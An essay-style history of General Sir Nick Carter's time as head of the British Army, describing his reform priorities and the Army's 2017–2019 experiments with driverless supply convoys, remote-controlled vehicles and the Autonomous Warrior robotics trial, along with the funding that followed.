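# General Sir Nick Carter as Head of the British Army (2014–2018) and the Army's Experiments with Robots

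## What Carter wanted to change as head of the Army

General Sir Nick Carter is a retired British officer who was Chief of the General Staff (CGS), the Army's professional head, from 5 September 2014 to June 2018. He then served as Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS), the head of all three services, until November 2021. In roughly his last year as CGS, the Army tested driverless supply convoys and prepared a larger robotics trial, Autonomous Warrior, which it ran after he left the post. In 2020, as CDS, he said that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. But he spoke very little about robots in public while he led the Army. His main concerns then were recovery from Afghanistan, the threat from Russia and a shortage of soldiers.

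Carter joined the Army in 1978, served in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq, and commanded NATO forces in southern Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 and 2012 he designed Army 2020, a plan to restructure the Army, which the government could no longer afford at its existing size. He later had to carry out the plan as CGS.

### What the head of the Army can decide

The CGS is responsible for producing an Army that can fight, and reports to the CDS, according to UK Defence Journal. He also has a right of direct access to the defence secretary and the prime minister. Reforms that the businessman Lord Levene proposed in 2011 gave the service chiefs their own budgets, and with them a great deal of power. *Is Defence’s Latest Operating Model Fit for Purpose?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, says that budget holders could ignore defence-wide processes completely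 because they owned the money and the people.

Carter gave a more modest account in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), telling MPs that much of the equipment his soldiers relied on was paid for from other people's budgets. Joint Forces Command, which served all three services, paid for his communications and for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), and the Royal Air Force's command paid for air defence that mattered to him. Surveillance drones are ISR equipment, so a CGS who wanted more of them may well have needed another commander's agreement. David Stephens, the Army's director of resources, told the same hearing that the Army received its budget from the centre of the Ministry of Defence and would spend £12 billion on equipment by 2021.

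Promotion to Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS) did not give Carter full control of the Army either. According to a government statement published by the UK Parliament, the CDS gained command of the service chiefs only under a later reform. From June 2018 Carter could press his successor, General Mark Carleton-Smith, to invest in robots, but he no longer controlled the Army's budget.

### Remote control and autonomy

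An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard, but a person may still control it remotely, watching through its cameras and steering it over a radio link. An autonomous machine does some or all of the task without a person directing each step. For example, a soldier gives it a destination, and software picks the route and avoids obstacles. Many machines can work both ways. The difference matters for an army that is short of people, because remote control takes a soldier out of danger but still keeps that soldier busy with one machine, whereas autonomy might allow one soldier to look after several.

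The Ministry of Defence has used "autonomous" in a much narrower sense. The campaign group Drone Wars UK (2011) quoted a ministry document that required an autonomous system to understand its situation as well as a human would. The ministry conceded in it that companies might call their products autonomous when the military would not. It wanted to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones because of the moral and legal implications, though Drone Wars UK suspected that public relations was also a reason. A later official definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent" and to choose a course of action without human oversight. Another campaign group, Article 36, objected in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that this definition was so futuristic that it undermined the government's promise not to develop autonomous weapons.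 A lorry that follows the vehicle in front with nobody at the wheel is automated by the ministry's test, although it would be called autonomous in ordinary usage and in most of the publicity around military robots.

### After Afghanistan

Carter set out his programme in February 2015 at Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute in London. Carter (2015) said in *The Future of the British Army* that his most important task was to restore the Army's readiness. Since 2007 it had bent itself "out of shape" to fight insurgents in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan. It had gained experienced soldiers and a good deal of specialised equipment, but it had lost practice at expeditions and at combining infantry, armour and artillery in one battle. Parts of its core equipment also needed attention.

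He offered a new doctrine, Integrated Action, to go with this. Under it, a commander first decides what outcome he wants, then works out which audiences matter to it, including allies and civilians as well as the enemy, and what effect he needs to have on each. He chooses his methods last, anywhere from persuasion to force. Carter thought that modern wars depended on perception at least as much as on captured ground, and that Russia had understood this.

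Two new formations followed from the doctrine. 77 Brigade brought together the Army's specialists in psychological operations, media and stabilisation. The 1st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Brigade had few troops of its own and was meant to draw on whatever the other services could supply. Carter made his one reference to an uncrewed system while explaining this second brigade. He said that the Reaper, an armed drone flown remotely by a crew on the ground, could stay up for another 12 hours on a surveillance task if its weapons were removed. He used this as an example of the sort of thing that Army officers had not grown up knowing and that a new generation of staff officers needed to know. He said nothing about buying drones for the Army, or about robots on the ground.

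He also wanted a "smarter" relationship with industry, which he believed could help deliver military capability in new ways. But the following year he told MPs that his headquarters lacked commercial skills and that he could not drive as good a bargain as he would have liked. The Army had hired the consultancy McKinsey to help. He also raised productivity repeatedly. In 2017 he was promoting a scheme in which soldiers suggested ways to save money, which was being piloted at the Royal School of Artillery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2017).

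At Chatham House, Carter called talent management his "number-one priority" as CGS, because the young white men who had traditionally filled the ranks were becoming scarcer. He estimated that within about five years a quarter of recruits would have to come from ethnic minorities. He also wanted careers that women would not feel pushed to leave.

### Strike

The government's defence review of November 2015 gave Carter his largest project. It committed the Army to fielding a war-fighting division of 40,000 troops. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *SDSR 2015 and the Army* (2017) describes this division as two armoured infantry brigades and one Strike brigade, with their supporting units. Strike was a new concept for medium-weight brigades that could travel up to about 2,000 km in their own vehicles and then fight spread out.

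Carter made the case for it to the House of Commons Defence Committee in June 2016. He argued that a state such as Russia could use missiles and air defences to keep British ships and aircraft away from a region. If the Army could get there overland under its own power, ministers would have an option that did not depend on controlling the sea or the air. Carter also expected battlefields to be larger and more heavily populated. He argued that a force that could spread out and regroup quickly would dominate more ground than its numbers suggested and make good use of the Army's junior leaders, whom he considered one of its great strengths.

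Carter planned to build the brigades around Ajax, a tracked armoured vehicle of about 40 tonnes. The Army had first wanted it to replace its old reconnaissance vehicles, but Carter argued that it had proved capable of much more. Each brigade would have two Ajax regiments, each with 50 to 60 of the vehicles, and probably two infantry battalions in a second type of armoured vehicle. The Army later chose the wheeled Boxer for the infantry. Carter expected an initial capability in 2021.

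Carter planned to work out how Strike should operate by trying it, as the Army had done with mechanised forces in the 1930s. This was a change from Army 2020. Before the 2015 review, the House of Commons Defence Committee had found "no definitive evidence" of active experimentation behind that plan. Valpolini (2017) reported that the Household Cavalry Regiment was testing Strike concepts in Canada with stand-in vehicles because the real ones had not yet arrived. By then, Major General Chris Tickell, the Army's director of capability, was saying the first brigade would reach initial capability in 2023, two years later than Carter had told MPs.

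In *Dynamic security threats and the British Army*, his January 2018 speech at RUSI, Carter (2018) spoke of a "programme of experimentation". The example he gave was about trailers, although the Army was also testing robots by then. The Germans had hitched trailers to their armoured vehicles in 1940, and by doing the same the Army could send fewer supply vehicles behind a Strike column. The next test was to be a drive to a NATO exercise in Norway that autumn.

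In the same speech he asked for a general renewal of the Army's heavy equipment. The last renewal on that scale had begun in 1985 and produced the Challenger tank, the Warrior infantry fighting vehicle and the AS90 gun, which were all still in service. He wanted a better protected Challenger with more firepower and range, an upgraded Warrior, new communications, defences against aircraft and missiles, and better ways to find targets far behind the enemy's front line.

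Strike had to share a budget with this long list. Some critics argued that Carter's backing for Strike, and the priority he gave to Boxer, ended any prospect of a credible armoured division. They had some grounds for this, since Army 2020 had provided for three armoured brigades and the new division had two. When an MP asked in 2016 what the £12 billion for equipment would buy, Carter named Strike first and the gaps in the division second. He would not have accepted that Strike and the division were rivals, because in his plan the Strike brigade belonged to the division. He told the same hearing that by 2025 he wanted to field two armoured infantry brigades and, "ideally", a Strike brigade beside them. That required several new or rebuilt fleets of vehicles to arrive at about the same time. The government dropped the Strike brigades in its Integrated Review of 2021, two years before the first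 was due to be ready and while Carter was still CDS.

### Too few soldiers

Carter often raised a problem that robots might have helped with. In June 2017 he opened RUSI's annual Land Warfare Conference with a list of questions for the officers and experts attending. Wavell Room's *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2017* (2017), a report by an online forum for military debate, lists thirteen of them. One was how to make up for a lack of mass, the military term for sheer numbers. Another was how to develop "the means and concepts to fight at arm's length", using surveillance and long-range fire to spare the Army's own troops. Others dealt with recruitment, influence, working with allies and fighting without control of the air. Some in the audience felt that the Army's leaders had "more questions than answers".

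As Wavell Room recorded it, the question about mass included an answer, which was to use the "whole force", including reservists, and prepare to expand in a crisis. An enthusiast for robots could have answered both questions with machines.

Carter endorsed robotics in a statement that Defence Online (2017) published in May 2017, ahead of DSEI, a large arms fair in London. The Army was to lead a conference there on robotic and autonomous systems that September. Carter called such systems "a potential game-changer". He argued that enemies were becoming more lethal, operations were speeding up and the Army's traditional advantage was eroding. He saw teaming soldiers with robots as the way to "an efficient, expeditionary and autonomy-enabled lethal force". Electronic Specifier's *General Sir Nick Carter confirmed to speak at DSEI 2017* (2017) carried the same words and gave 13 September as the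 date of his keynote at the fair.

The statement is direct evidence that he backed the idea as CGS, and its argument fits with his talk of productivity since 2015. But it was publicity, meant to attract companies and visitors to an exhibition, and it included no sum of money, type of machine or date. A year earlier, MPs had asked Carter and two colleagues 101 questions about the Army's future, and neither side had mentioned robots or drones.

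He could also be sceptical about machines as a substitute for troops. In a lecture to the British Commission for Military History, reported in Forces News' *War Is Not A Choice Warns Head Of The Army*, he listed the belief that wars can be won without "boots on the ground" among the fallacies of the day. He pointed to the growing use of proxy forces and of missiles fired from drones. The lecture is consistent with the DSEI statement, since a robot that works beside soldiers differs from a drone that replaces them. But it suggests that in those years he would have resisted any plan to pay for machines by cutting troops.

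Carter mentioned drones twice in his RUSI speech of January 2018, both times in describing Russia's forces. He said that in Ukraine the Russians had used electronic warfare to cue large numbers of drones, which found targets for very fast and accurate artillery fire. He also said that Russia's leaders knew "demography is not on their side", so they were developing weapons that needed fewer men, such as missiles, drones and two-man tanks.

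Britain had a similar but milder problem. Carter had told MPs in 2016 that the Army's traditional recruiting pool had shrunk by about 25% in ten years, and Forces News reported that the Army was 4,000 soldiers short of its target of 82,000. In the speech, he did not apply the Russian reasoning to his own Army. The "end strength" of 120,000 that he had told MPs he preferred was made up entirely of people, both regulars and reservists. By January 2018 he hoped to have nearer 140,000 after a mobilisation. The extra soldiers would be former regulars who still had a legal duty to return if called, and he wanted to rehearse calling them up, along with the rest of the reserve, in mid-2019.

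## The trials of 2017: new equipment, driverless convoys and resupply

The Army had two main routes to new technology in 2017. One was its own Army Warfighting Experiment (AWE), in which soldiers tried companies' prototypes on Salisbury Plain, though few of that year's prototypes were robots. The other was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a Ministry of Defence research agency that Carter did not command. Much of the work on driverless supply vehicles came from Dstl.

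### How an Army Warfighting Experiment works

An AWE begins with problems the Army wants solved. The steps are clearest in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AWE20 Agile Command, Control & Communication (Agile C3) Request For Information* (2019), which advertised the 2020 experiment on battlefield headquarters. The Army asked companies five questions, including how to make a headquarters harder to detect and how a commander could keep control while on the move. Companies had from July to the end of September 2019 to describe their products on standard forms, which officials planned to sift in early October. Those that got through would go on to a "Dragon's Den", named after the television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

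In a later AWE, technical experts from Dstl helped to choose among 159 systems that companies had submitted. After selection, the Army's trials units check that the products work. According to the British Army, the unit that tests vehicles checks whether they can cross rough ground and handle safely when the driver is wearing night-vision goggles, and how easily soldiers can repair them. For AWE20, this stage was to run from January to March 2020, with the main field trial late that year.

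In the field trial, troops use the products in a mock battle. Someone involved told Forces News that testing by the eventual users, "rather than just scientists or engineers", stopped the Army from making assumptions about how they would use the equipment. Lieutenant Colonel Nick Serle, who commanded the Infantry Trials and Development Unit, said that the Army wanted to find out what products industry had and help develop them, so that they would be ready if the Army decided to buy.

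During the 2017 experiment, Serle's unit collected soldiers' comments on tablet computers using software from 4C Strategies. In the company's publication *Army Warfighting Experiment 17*, he said that the final report, and how people used its evidence, would decide whether the experiment had succeeded. DE&S (Defence Equipment and Support), the ministry's buying agency, expects the results of an AWE to inform later investment decisions. In April 2018 Shephard Media, a defence news outlet, quoted an Army robotics officer who said that the aim was to give industry clear feedback on what the user needs.

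Companies took part in AWE20 at their own expense, although small firms could ask for limited funding. The ministry warned companies that taking part might not lead to a contract.

Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry and industry, ran many of the Army's experiments. Its magazine, *Inform* (2015), distinguishes controlled experiments from exploratory ones. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, hold the rest steady and measure the effect, which Niteworks found hard to do with large numbers of troops. In an exploratory experiment, people try something to see what happens and which practical problems come up. A month-long AWE with 72 products is much closer to the exploratory kind. It can show that soldiers like a device, or that it breaks in the mud, but it is weak evidence that a unit equipped with it would fight better.

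### When the series began

Official accounts disagree about when the series began. The British Army's web article *Experiment, modernise, win* puts its "inception" in 2018, which cannot be right because troops were taking part in AWE 17 in March 2017. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DE&S and British Army launch the Army Warfighting Experiment (AWE) 20*, published in September 2019, says the programme had been running for ten years and was previously called URBEX, short for "urban experimentation". *Army Warfighting Experiment 2020* (2020), an article in the buying agency's magazine, Desider, gives the same former name. The series therefore began in about 2009, some five years before Carter became CGS, and had taken its present name by early 2017.

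Robots were not a priority for Army experiments when Carter took over. In 2015 Major Yann Searle of Army Headquarters told Niteworks that the five-year plan for combat experiments mainly covered armoured vehicles, equipment for soldiers on foot, and command and communications. The "absolute priority" for the next two years was a medium-weight force, the idea that became Strike. That May, more than 200 British troops went to France to fight mock battles in a purpose-built town with 19 borrowed French armoured vehicles. They had to answer 52 questions about what a wheeled vehicle of that kind could do for the Army.

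### AWE 17

Companies submitted more than 275 proposals for AWE 17, from which the organisers chose 72 products, according to Defence Online's *New kit tested in AWE* (2017). 4C Strategies put the number of technologies at 80. Serle directed the month-long field trial, which involved all of the Army's trials units and some American soldiers. The 200 troops who gathered on Salisbury Plain for the third phase came from the 1st Battalion of the Mercian Regiment, 45 Commando of the Royal Marines and 51 Squadron of the RAF Regiment, the air force's ground troops.

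Most of the equipment they tested was not robotic. It included new assault ladders, a 56-foot portable bridge, a water bottle that sterilised itself, and a hoist with pulleys that could lift a casualty out of an armoured vehicle through the turret or the rear door. Soldier (2017), the Army's magazine, also showed a portable solar panel, a climbing kit for escaping from buildings up to 15 metres high, and a machine that extracted 1,000 litres of drinking water a day from the air. Shephard Media's *MoD tests Thermoteknix night vision kit* (2017) describes a night-vision device and a thermal imager. The ladders and climbing kit suited a series that had started with fighting in towns.

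Of the 16 or so products that these outlets named, the only two uncrewed ones were aircraft. The Black Hornet is a remotely controlled helicopter, about ten centimetres long and weighing 16 grams, that sends live pictures to a soldier who wants to see behind a wall or hedge. According to HistoryNet's *ARMY WARFIGHTING EXPERIMENT 2017*, NATO forces had used it in Afghanistan since 2011, and Britain was the first country to use it on operations. The other aircraft, the Marshal, was a pilotless supply helicopter that could lift 130 kg. It was closer to the robotics work that followed because it might have taken over a dangerous job from a human crew.

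James Morris, who headed the land section of the buying agency's technology office, called AWE 17 "a huge success". He was more cautious about its effects, saying that "hopefully" the lessons would inform future purchases.

### Driverless convoys

Supply was a sensible first use for robots. British and American troops had died in Afghanistan while driving supplies to the front, and an unarmed driverless lorry raises few of the moral and legal objections to an armed machine.

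In November 2017 the Ministry of Defence drew attention to press reports of a trial with the US Army. In the trial, British soldiers steered light 4x4 vehicles remotely with Xbox-style controllers. A driverless British truck also led American trucks in an uncrewed convoy, which the ministry called a world first. Harriett Baldwin, a defence minister, said that delivering food, fuel and ammunition remotely would help save soldiers' lives. She credited the ministry's investment in science and technology but announced no order for vehicles.

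The convoy appears to have been part of a three-year programme that Dstl ran with the US Army's research centre for ground vehicles. Dstl's *Coalition Autonomous Systems* describes the final experiment, held in 2019 at Camp Grayling, a training area in Michigan. Operators could control the lead vehicle in several ways. In one, they marked waypoints on its route, and it drove itself from one to the next. The vehicles behind used only their own sensors and the data that the vehicles in front sent them. British and American trucks drove in the same convoy, all fitted with the American centre's autonomous technology.

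Unlike the games controllers, trucks that follow the one in front by themselves could free soldiers for other work, because only the first truck would need a driver. Soldiers would still have to guard the convoy and repair the trucks.

Dstl and its partners tried to link the whole supply chain at Camp Grayling, from planning software and robotic loading vehicles to the convoy and the small machines that carried supplies forward from it. Major Andrew Scruggs of the US Army said it was difficult to get systems from different countries and companies "to all talk together". Brigadier Darrell Amison, who was responsible for the British Army's supply and support equipment, said that the trials had rapidly developed the Army's thinking and that bringing the results into its main modernisation programmes was "now a priority". That work had still to be done in September 2019.

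### The last mile

In spring 2017 the ministry offered £3 million for ideas about how autonomous vehicles could carry supplies from a base or a logistics vehicle to the troops who were fighting. Dstl led the competition, and a spokesman told Soldier magazine that it especially wanted to hear from developers of commercial delivery drones and farm robots. The ministry hoped to adapt machines that civilian companies were already paying to develop.

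Dstl announced the winners that September at the DSEI arms fair. The October issue of Soldier (2017) described a range of resupply machines and the technology to guide them, much of it on show at the fair, but did not make clear which had won. The companies 2iC and Blue Bear were working on a system that would let a soldier call for supplies by pressing a button. The soldier would wear a "smart vest", which might eventually count the rounds fired and call for a drone automatically. SteelRock offered a drone that could carry 20 kg and fly for up to two hours. BAE Systems was developing Ironclad, a small armoured ground vehicle for loads of up to 500 kg.

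Several teams were working on navigation. Aberystwyth University and the defence company QinetiQ wanted a vehicle to follow the kind of instructions an officer might give a soldier, such as to follow the river for three miles and then turn left, by recognising landmarks through its cameras. Barnard Microsystems was designing drones that could navigate by sight without GPS, and Plextek proposed a small radar to help drones detect trees and wires in the dark. Much of this was still at the planning stage. BAE, for instance, promised that "future versions" of Ironclad would drive themselves to a destination and avoid obstacles.

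The competition then moved into field trials. Specialist operators controlled the machines during its second phase, which included experiments on Salisbury Plain, according to Shephard Media's *UK pushes on with autonomous Last Mile challenge*. Dstl added a third phase to let potential military users operate them, and it scheduled more experiments before phase two ended in summer 2019. Trials with specialists could show that the machines worked, but not that a tired infantryman could manage them under fire. At Camp Grayling, small ground vehicles and drones from the competition spent three weeks delivering sample loads of ammunition, food and medical supplies before the final demonstration.

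### The ministry's case for human-machine teams

In May 2018, shortly before Carter left his post as head of the Army, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* set out why the ministry wanted such machines. This joint concept note, meant to guide thinking across all three services, came from the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, whose director issued the foreword together with the ministry's chief scientific adviser. The chiefs of staff, including Carter, had directed its publication, but that is weak evidence for attributing the argument to him.

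The centre argued that military advantage would go to whoever combined people and machines best. Machines did not yet perform as well as a human brain, so commanders had to learn what people and machines each did better and divide the work accordingly. The first benefit it listed was physical mass that depended less and less on the number of human combatants. This directly answered Carter's question to the 2017 Land Warfare Conference about how to make up for a lack of mass. The centre also expected surveillance and weapons to reach further and stay in place longer, and commanders to make better use of information.

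It preferred automation to remote control because a remotely controlled machine needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam and which uses scarce bandwidth. A more automated machine depends less on that link.

The centre expected the change to come in three overlapping phases, but declined to put dates on them. At first, robots would "augment" existing forces, mostly under remote control and with a few automatic functions. The 4x4s with their games controllers fit this description well. In the second phase, which included automated delivery of supplies, robots would work in "parallel" with older equipment. Finally, they would "supersede" some of that equipment.

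The centre's model for this was the way aircraft overtook battleships. Between the world wars, navies put most of their money into battleships, which grew larger, faster and better armoured without gaining any fundamentally new ability. Aircraft began as scouts that helped the ships aim their guns, but by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated war at sea. This is only one case, chosen with hindsight, in which the cheap newcomer won, so an army can learn little from it about which of its present machines will be overtaken.

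The centre acknowledged serious obstacles. Some AI systems behaved unpredictably and could not explain their decisions, which made them hard to certify as safe. Commercial firms were also outspending governments and hiring the scarce experts. The centre repeated the ministry's policy that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous systems. Article 36 had thought this promise too weak because of how the ministry defined autonomy.

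Its account of the third phase mentioned heavy armoured vehicles among the equipment that might become obsolete, because they burn so much fuel that an enemy could stop them by sending swarms of cheap drones and loitering munitions against the tankers that supply them. This was awkward for the Army, since Carter had asked for a better protected Challenger and an upgraded Warrior four months earlier.

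## Autonomous Warrior, 2018: preparation, trials and results

The Army planned Autonomous Warrior during Carter's last year as CGS and held it about five months after he left the post. It was the Army Warfighting Experiment (AWE) for 2018 and the first in the series to focus on robotic and autonomous systems (RAS).

### From Carter to Carleton-Smith

By June 2017 the Army had opened a "Capability Spotlight" on robotics and had a Chief Robotics Officer, Lieutenant Colonel Peter Hale. Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that helps companies find public funding, described the spotlight's aim in a notice, *Army Warfighting Experiment (AWE)* (2017). The Army wanted to find robotic equipment it could afford and bring into use in the short to medium term, and it planned a large experiment for autumn 2018. Hale invited companies to a workshop in Farnborough on 30 June. In August the Army asked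 for proposals by 1 September.

The Army wanted products in five areas: situational awareness, movement, firepower, protection and supply. In its August call, which Innovate UK Business Connect also published, it expected the experiment to last two or three weeks at several sites, probably linked by a computer simulation of a brigade fighting within a division. Staff from the companies might operate the machines instead of soldiers. The exercise the next year was longer but on a smaller military scale, with one battlegroup on Salisbury Plain. A battlegroup is a mixed force built around a single regiment or battalion, and a brigade usually contains several.

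By April 2018 the Army expected 72 platforms from 46 companies, according to Shephard Media, and planned to send a paper to an executive committee after the demonstration. Carter was still CGS, so the Army planned the exercise, and apparently did most of the selection, under his command. But the notices to industry named Hale as the contact, and Carter did not mention the exercise in his RUSI speech that January.

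Mark Lancaster, the armed forces minister, launched Autonomous Warrior on 20 June 2018 at RUSI's Land Warfare Conference. General Mark Carleton-Smith, who had just succeeded Carter, used his first speech as CGS to call for "some big bets" on technologies that might bring an exponential advantage, according to the Ministry of Defence. In the ministry's *British Army set to redefine warfare with joint Autonomous Warrior*, officials said the new technology would play "a key role" in Strike, Carter's main project.

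The trials began on 12 November, but sources disagree about when they ended. Hawser's *Getting To Grips With Robots* (2018) gives 12 December, but it appeared three days into the exercise, so it can only have reported the planned date. Shephard Media's *British Army calls for speedy adoption of manned-unmanned teaming* gives 5 December. Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, photographed demonstrations on Salisbury Plain on 10 December, so some activity continued after the 5th.

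### Troops and products

The Royal Tank Regiment battlegroup, from 1 Armoured Infantry Brigade, supplied most of the troops and handled command and control. Over 200 people took part, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Army start biggest military robot exercise in British history, Defence Secretary announces*. They included Royal Marines, RAF personnel and a US Army platoon from Fort Benning in Georgia that specialises in testing equipment. A full battlegroup usually has several hundred soldiers or more, so the exercise was better suited to showing how small units might use robots than how a whole battlegroup might.

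Soldiers and companies worked together for four weeks, and the best products went into a final battlegroup experiment under the hardest simulated conditions. C4ISRNET, an American military technology outlet, described a mock attack on an enemy position. Robotic engineering vehicles opened a way through an obstacle, a small quadcopter sent back infrared pictures, and armoured infantry then drove in. Elsewhere, troops tried drones that used radar to find buried bombs, and small two-wheeled robots that they threw into buildings to look for enemy fighters.

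Published figures for the number of products range from 31 to 79, mainly because they refer to different stages. TechRadar's *Self-driving tanks, drones and throwable micro-robots* gives the fullest account. Companies sent in 121 applications, which experts cut to 104. After a "show and tell", the Army chose 79 products from 49 companies for the next stage. In the final tests, soldiers used 31 products from 21 companies.

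The 72 platforms and 46 companies that the Army expected in April look like this same shortlist after a few withdrawals. So does the ministry's figure of "over 70" products on the opening day. DE&S, the ministry's buying agency, instead wrote of "over 50 robotic, autonomous and supporting systems", which may be the number that companies brought to the Plain. The products included supporting equipment that was not robotic, such as an augmented reality display and guns for disrupting drones. Stars and Stripes gave slightly different totals: 122 submissions, 50 products selected and 36 kept for future consideration after the trials. These readings are guesses, because the outlets did not define their totals. UK Defence Journal printed "over 50" and "over 70" in the same article without explaining the difference.

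### What happened in the field

One of the Army's own Warriors, the tracked infantry fighting vehicles that Carter had wanted to upgrade, improved more than any other machine. According to Colonel Peter Rowell, who worked on the Army's capability strategy, "a very small company" had offered to automate it (Husseini, 2019, *Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2018 and the future of battlefield robots*). At first the vehicle could do little more than drive slowly around a car park, but by the end of the trials it was crossing Salisbury Plain at over 50 km/h.

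Forces News' *Autonomous Warrior* reports that Digital Concepts Engineering fitted the Warrior's remote-control equipment and that cameras on the vehicle sent pictures to a driver, who steered with a joystick and could be 10 km away. A person sat in the vehicle for safety. According to C4ISRNET, soldiers or engineers could fit such kits to a standard vehicle within a few hours, so the Army could convert vehicles it already owned.

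Rowell imagined sending an empty Warrior first into a heavily defended town, where the leading vehicle would attract bullets and roadside bombs. Four weeks was quick for the engineering, but a fast drive across the Plain with someone aboard was a much easier test. In a town, an empty vehicle would have to keep its radio link among buildings, possibly while an enemy tried to jam it.

The Army had wanted drones to show forward troops what was over the next hill or behind a wood. Rowell said the noisier drones also "fundamentally changed how people were acting and manoeuvring", both when they flew over the enemy and when the enemy flew them over friendly forces. Operators began using them to flush opponents out of hiding or herd them towards a particular place. A laboratory test would probably have missed this effect, which might fade once soldiers got used to drones or had a good way of shooting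 them down.

Troops also found their own uses for the ground vehicles. One American soldier said the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, was helpful for surveillance because it carried a camera. Squads wanted to use ground vehicles when entering buildings and to carry supplies. They also wanted to ride on them, but safety rules prohibited this. Lieutenant Colonel Nick Serle, who directed the exercise, thought a future vehicle might not need a seat and steering wheel and could be ridden more like a Segway. Private Austin Meggison, an American infantryman, found an uncrewed amphibious vehicle called the Hippo "really easy to use". He used it to move casualties across a field without exposing himself to fire.

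Despite the exercise's name, much of this was remote control. A person steered the Warrior, and operators in a bunker controlled the tractors that cleared roadblocks. Titan Strike, a tracked QinetiQ vehicle that carried a machine gun, was one of the clearer cases of autonomy. Stars and Stripes reported that it had self-driving software but needed a human operator to fire the gun. UK Defence Journal described the weapon as "under 100% human control". Probably no vehicle on the Plain met the ministry's strict definition of autonomy.

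Major Gareth Morris, a British officer on exchange with the US Army, told Stars and Stripes that robotics was about "increasing combat power without necessarily increasing the size of an army". Remote control protects a Warrior's driver but doesn't remove the need for one, which limits what the exercise could contribute to Carter's question about mass.

MIT Technology Review reported that Drone Wars UK had accused the ministry that same month of "actively funding" work towards fully autonomous killer drones. The accusation was about research by government agencies, laboratories and contractors, so human control of Titan Strike's gun does not refute it.

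### Radio links and slow purchasing

In January 2019 C4ISRNET reported several difficulties. Serle said robots were competing for radio frequencies and could "start cutting each other out", especially when they sent high-definition video. Sharper video meant giving something up elsewhere. Trevor Taylor, a specialist in defence purchasing at RUSI, said Army leaders would need convincing that an enemy could not easily jam the new systems.

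The ministry's doctrine centre had raised both problems in May 2018. They get worse as an army adds remotely controlled machines, because each needs its own link. Serle also thought no single robot would be enough. He wanted something in the air and something on the ground, with an information system passing data between them, and that system would also depend on radio.

Carleton-Smith wanted soldiers to have some of the equipment within 12 to 18 months, according to Major General Chris Tickell, the Army's director of capability. Taylor doubted that the ministry's usual purchasing methods would allow this and thought the ministry might have to devise new ones. He asked how it would handle requirements, business cases, competitive tendering and safety cases. Tickell said that success or failure would "absolutely hinge on what happens after the experiment".

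### What the trial could not show

The ministry, DE&S and the officers in charge gave no measurements of military performance in their public accounts of the exercise. They did not say how many casualties the robots had prevented in the mock battles, how much faster troops had taken a position or how many more targets they had found. They also did not compare the troops with a similar unit that had no robots. The paper for the executive committee may have contained more.

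The exercise was in any case poorly suited to such a comparison. Rowell said that one of its principal aims, "if not its principal aim", was to let companies develop their systems rapidly with real operators. Companies went through several generations of their products in the four weeks, which was useful to them but meant that the Warrior used in the last week differed from the one used in the first. The soldiers had presumably also become better at using robots. Only a controlled experiment with fixed designs could have shown whether robots helped a unit to win.

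A separate Australian exercise, also called Autonomous Warrior 2018, did produce published measurements. It was part of a research programme that Australia shares with Britain, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Pongracic (2019), in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, reported that a single operator managed 17 uncrewed assets, six of them live, and that mission completeness averaged more than 92%. The researchers also asked about workload and trust. Later trials can try to improve on the completion rate, although it does not prove that robots beat a conventional force.

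In the approach to robotics it published three years after the British exercise, the British Army (2022) called the advantages it expected "illustrative" and said that it still needed further experiments to test and quantify them.

### The money that followed

Gavin Williamson, the defence secretary, announced £66 million for Army robotics on 5 March 2019, at a conference in London about using the results of Autonomous Warrior. The Ministry of Defence's *Army robotics receive £66-million boost* lists three purposes: very small drones for surveillance, equipment for driving fighting vehicles by remote control, and autonomous vehicles for delivering supplies. The money came from the ministry's new £160 million Transformation Fund. Williamson wanted some of the equipment to reach places such as Estonia, Afghanistan and Iraq before the end of the year.

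The ministry gave no breakdown of the £66 million across the three projects. TechRadar reported £31 million for surveillance drones, £32 million for a system called Theseus and £12 million for robotic combat vehicles, which add up to £75 million. The Theseus figure may be a misprint for £23 million, which would make the total exactly £66 million. The official total is safer to use.

A month later the Army gave a higher figure. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Craig, who was responsible for the Army's RAS, told a conference that it was investing more than £100 million in four projects. Rovery explains the difference in *UK boosts funding further for robotics and autonomous systems*. In February Williamson had announced another £23 million for robotic fighting vehicles, which brought the ministry's contribution to £89 million. The Army would match the funding for projects that succeeded, and the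 total could reach £183 million. Matching the whole £89 million would give only £178 million, so the £183 million must include other funding.

Carleton-Smith's "big bets" were still small at this stage. The day after Williamson's speech, the Ministry of Defence said it would spend £18.4 billion on land equipment over ten years. The £66 million was equal to less than 0.5 per cent of that, and even £183 million would have been about 1 per cent.

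### Teaming crews with robots

After Autonomous Warrior, the Army devoted its next experiment, AWE 19, to robots that the crew of a vehicle or helicopter could control while doing their usual jobs. This was meant to try to address the main weakness of remote control. The Defence and Security Accelerator, a ministry body that funds new technology, set out the requirements in its *Competition document* (2019). It wanted a partly autonomous robot that an existing crew member, such as a commander or gunner, could operate with limited training and without constant steering. If the radio link failed or the operator was busy, the robot had to continue safely by itself for a short time, such as five minutes. The Accelerator also wanted robots that could eventually scout up to 8 km ahead of the crew.

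It planned to assess the operator's mental burden during the demonstration. The test was otherwise meant to be undemanding. Company staff would do most of the operating on the ground, all demonstrations would take place in daylight, and no scenario would involve combat or avoiding an enemy.

The Accelerator first offered £1.8 million, with the demonstration due in March 2020. By September 2019 it had raised the sum to £3 million and chosen projects led by Leonardo, General Dynamics UK, QinetiQ, Horiba-Mira, SCISYS and Tekever (Defence and Security Accelerator, *Army boosts UK prosperity with £3m funding through DASA autonomous competition*, 2019). The demonstration had been moved to April 2020 and was later moved again. Scott (2020) reported that QinetiQ had paired a crewed helicopter with a semi-autonomous drone on Salisbury Plain in June, and that the Army would see the result that September.

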